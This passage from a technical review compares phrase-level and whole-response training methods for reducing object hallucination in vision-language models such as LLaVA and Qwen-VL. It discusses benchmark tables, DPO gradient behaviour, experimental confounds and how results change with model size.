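The untrained model with a description also beats every whole-response model in the main comparison, where the best of them reached 85.4 percent. That comparison lists the untrained model without a description. If the whole-response models also answered directly, the gap between them and SCAPO is mostly due to the difference in answering procedure.

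On PhD, another benchmark for hallucination in question answering, SCAPO scored 72.6, compared with 66.6 for the untrained model and 70.3 for the best competitor. For this benchmark, the paper doesn't separate the effect of the description from that of SCAPO's training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

### The same data under two losses

HALVA and HA-DPO differ in their data as well as their loss. In an appendix, Sarkar and colleagues report retraining HA-DPO on HALVA's data after tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate for it. MME-Hall is the set of yes/no questions that they also used to choose HALVA's settings.

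| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRi (%) | AMBER yes/no, F1 | MME-Hall | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 | 1,511 |
| HA-DPO, its own data | 11.0 | 78.1 | 618.3 | 1,503 |
| HA-DPO, HALVA's data | 14.6 | 77.7 | 631.7 | 1,509 |
| HALVA | 11.7 | 83.4 | 665.0 | 1,527 |

With the same data, DPA lowered CHAIRi by 3.7 points, while whole-answer DPO lowered it by only 0.8. This is some of the best evidence for a phrase-level loss on general images. Yet DPO trained on HA-DPO's data did slightly better than HALVA, the model trained with DPA, so the choice of data mattered about as much as the loss. DPA cannot be used on HA-DPO's data because those descriptions have no matching pairs of phrases.

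The result is a little surprising, because HALVA's pairs are nearly identical texts, the format that should suit ordinary DPO best. The number of changes per description may explain it. Detailed descriptions have 11 altered phrases on average, and DPO sums the progress on all of them to set the size of each update. Suppose training has made each true phrase 1.65 times as likely relative to its false counterpart as it was at the start, a shift of 0.5 in the log ratio. With $\beta=0.5$, the total for 11 phrases is 2.75, and the factor $s$ in the DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Training nearly stops, though each error is only a little less likely than before. With a single altered phrase, $s$ would still be 0.44.

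DPA computes a separate training signal for each phrase, so progress on easy swaps doesn't weaken the signal for hard ones. This would be a benefit of span-level training, though DPO might get much of the same benefit from a smaller $\beta$ or from pairs with fewer changes.

HALVA's gain on AMBER's yes/no questions came mostly from its yes/no training examples, where DPA can't locate an error more finely than DPO can. If HA-DPO's second run included these examples, as the description of the data suggests, most of HALVA's 5.7-point lead over HA-DPO must come from some other difference between the losses.

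The most obvious candidate explanation is the divergence term, which keeps HALVA's predictions close to the original model's on part of LLaVA's instruction data. HA-DPO has no equivalent. DPO uses its reference model only on the answers in the preference pairs, which does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other tasks. The divergence term could also account for HALVA's unchanged VQAv2 and TextVQA scores. A localised loss doesn't preserve a model's abilities by itself, and FIRE-MPO needed a similar term even though its preference loss applied only to the edited spans. None of these comparisons tested ordinary DPO with HALVA's divergence term added.

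The second HA-DPO run also weakens the claim that whole-response loss functions damage general ability. When trained on HALVA's data, HA-DPO scored within two points of the untrained model on MME. Sarkar and colleagues don't report VQAv2, TextVQA or coverage for this run, so it is unclear whether HA-DPO's declines on those tests came from its loss function or its data.

### One reward for a whole description

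The comparison with GRPO holds more constant. SCAPO and the GRPO family share the base model, images, labels and training settings, and they all learn from new descriptions. They differ in how they turn the labels into a signal for each token. SCAPO divides each answer into parts, and it also leaves out GRPO's comparison with the other answers in a group. Normalising SCAPO's local rewards within a group, or giving each token the unnormalised average for its whole answer, could separate the effects of these two differences, but Long and colleagues' ablations include neither test.

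The comparison also depends on the choice of whole-answer reward. Hallucination rose when Long and colleagues rewarded the caption score, partly because that score gives extra weight to coverage. A pure penalty on hallucination had reduced coverage. A reward between the two, which penalizes false objects more heavily than the caption score does, might avoid both problems. SCAPO's reward is tuned to balance hallucination and coverage, so for a fair comparison the whole-answer reward should be tuned too.

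DPO also trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while SCAPO's model keeps writing new descriptions during training. The feedback differs too, since a judge's preferences between answers carry different information from a table of objects. SCAPO's 5.1-point lead over DPO in caption score therefore reflects all the differences between the two methods combined.

### How much the other choices matter

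Details unrelated to the training signal can affect results as much as the differences under study. When Yu and colleagues allowed random cropping of images during RLHF-V's training, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5 to 59.6 percent and VQAv2 accuracy fell from 80.0 to 77.1 percent. The effect of cropping on hallucination was twice that of replacing dense DPO with ordinary DPO. Cropping can remove an object that the text still mentions, which trains the model to describe objects that aren't in the image.

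Measurements of the same method also vary between papers. Sarkar and colleagues found that HA-DPO lowered CHAIRi by 4.4 points, whereas Lee measured a drop of 2.3. The software that runs a model can also change its captions. When Lee ran RLAIF-V in two implementations and compared 32 captions token by token, nine diverged at points where two tokens were almost equally likely. Such differences may average out over hundreds of images, but they are a good reason to be cautious about gaps of one or two points between papers.

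### Larger and newer models

The largest models in these comparisons have 13 billion parameters, and results differ even between 7 and 13 billion. HALVA's effect on descriptions nearly disappears in the larger LLaVA, while its gain on yes/no questions grows from 8.7 to 13.4 points. Effects on general ability can also change with model size. Lim and colleagues' self-correction method, which uses ordinary DPO, raised the smaller LLaVA's MME score but lowered the larger one's.

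SCAPO also improved a newer model less, raising the AMBER caption score by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with 6.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. The two models started at almost the same score (76.0 and 76.5), so the difference is unlikely to come from a lack of room for improvement. DOPA's vocabulary may fit the newer model less well because Long and colleagues built it from the objects that Qwen2.5-VL mentions. They did not train Qwen3-VL with GRPO or DPO, so it is unknown whether SCAPO keeps its lead over whole-response training on that model. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a stronger 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, and report that only 4.5 percent of its object mentions on Object HalBench were wrong, but they give no figure from before the training.

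It is unclear which method would work better for much stronger models. As errors become rarer, a whole-answer penalty falls on more correct words for each wrong one, which favours span-level training. But a detector's precision also falls as errors become rarer. Developers with large budgets can also sample far more answers than any of these studies did, and averaging over those answers would help whole-answer rewards localise errors.
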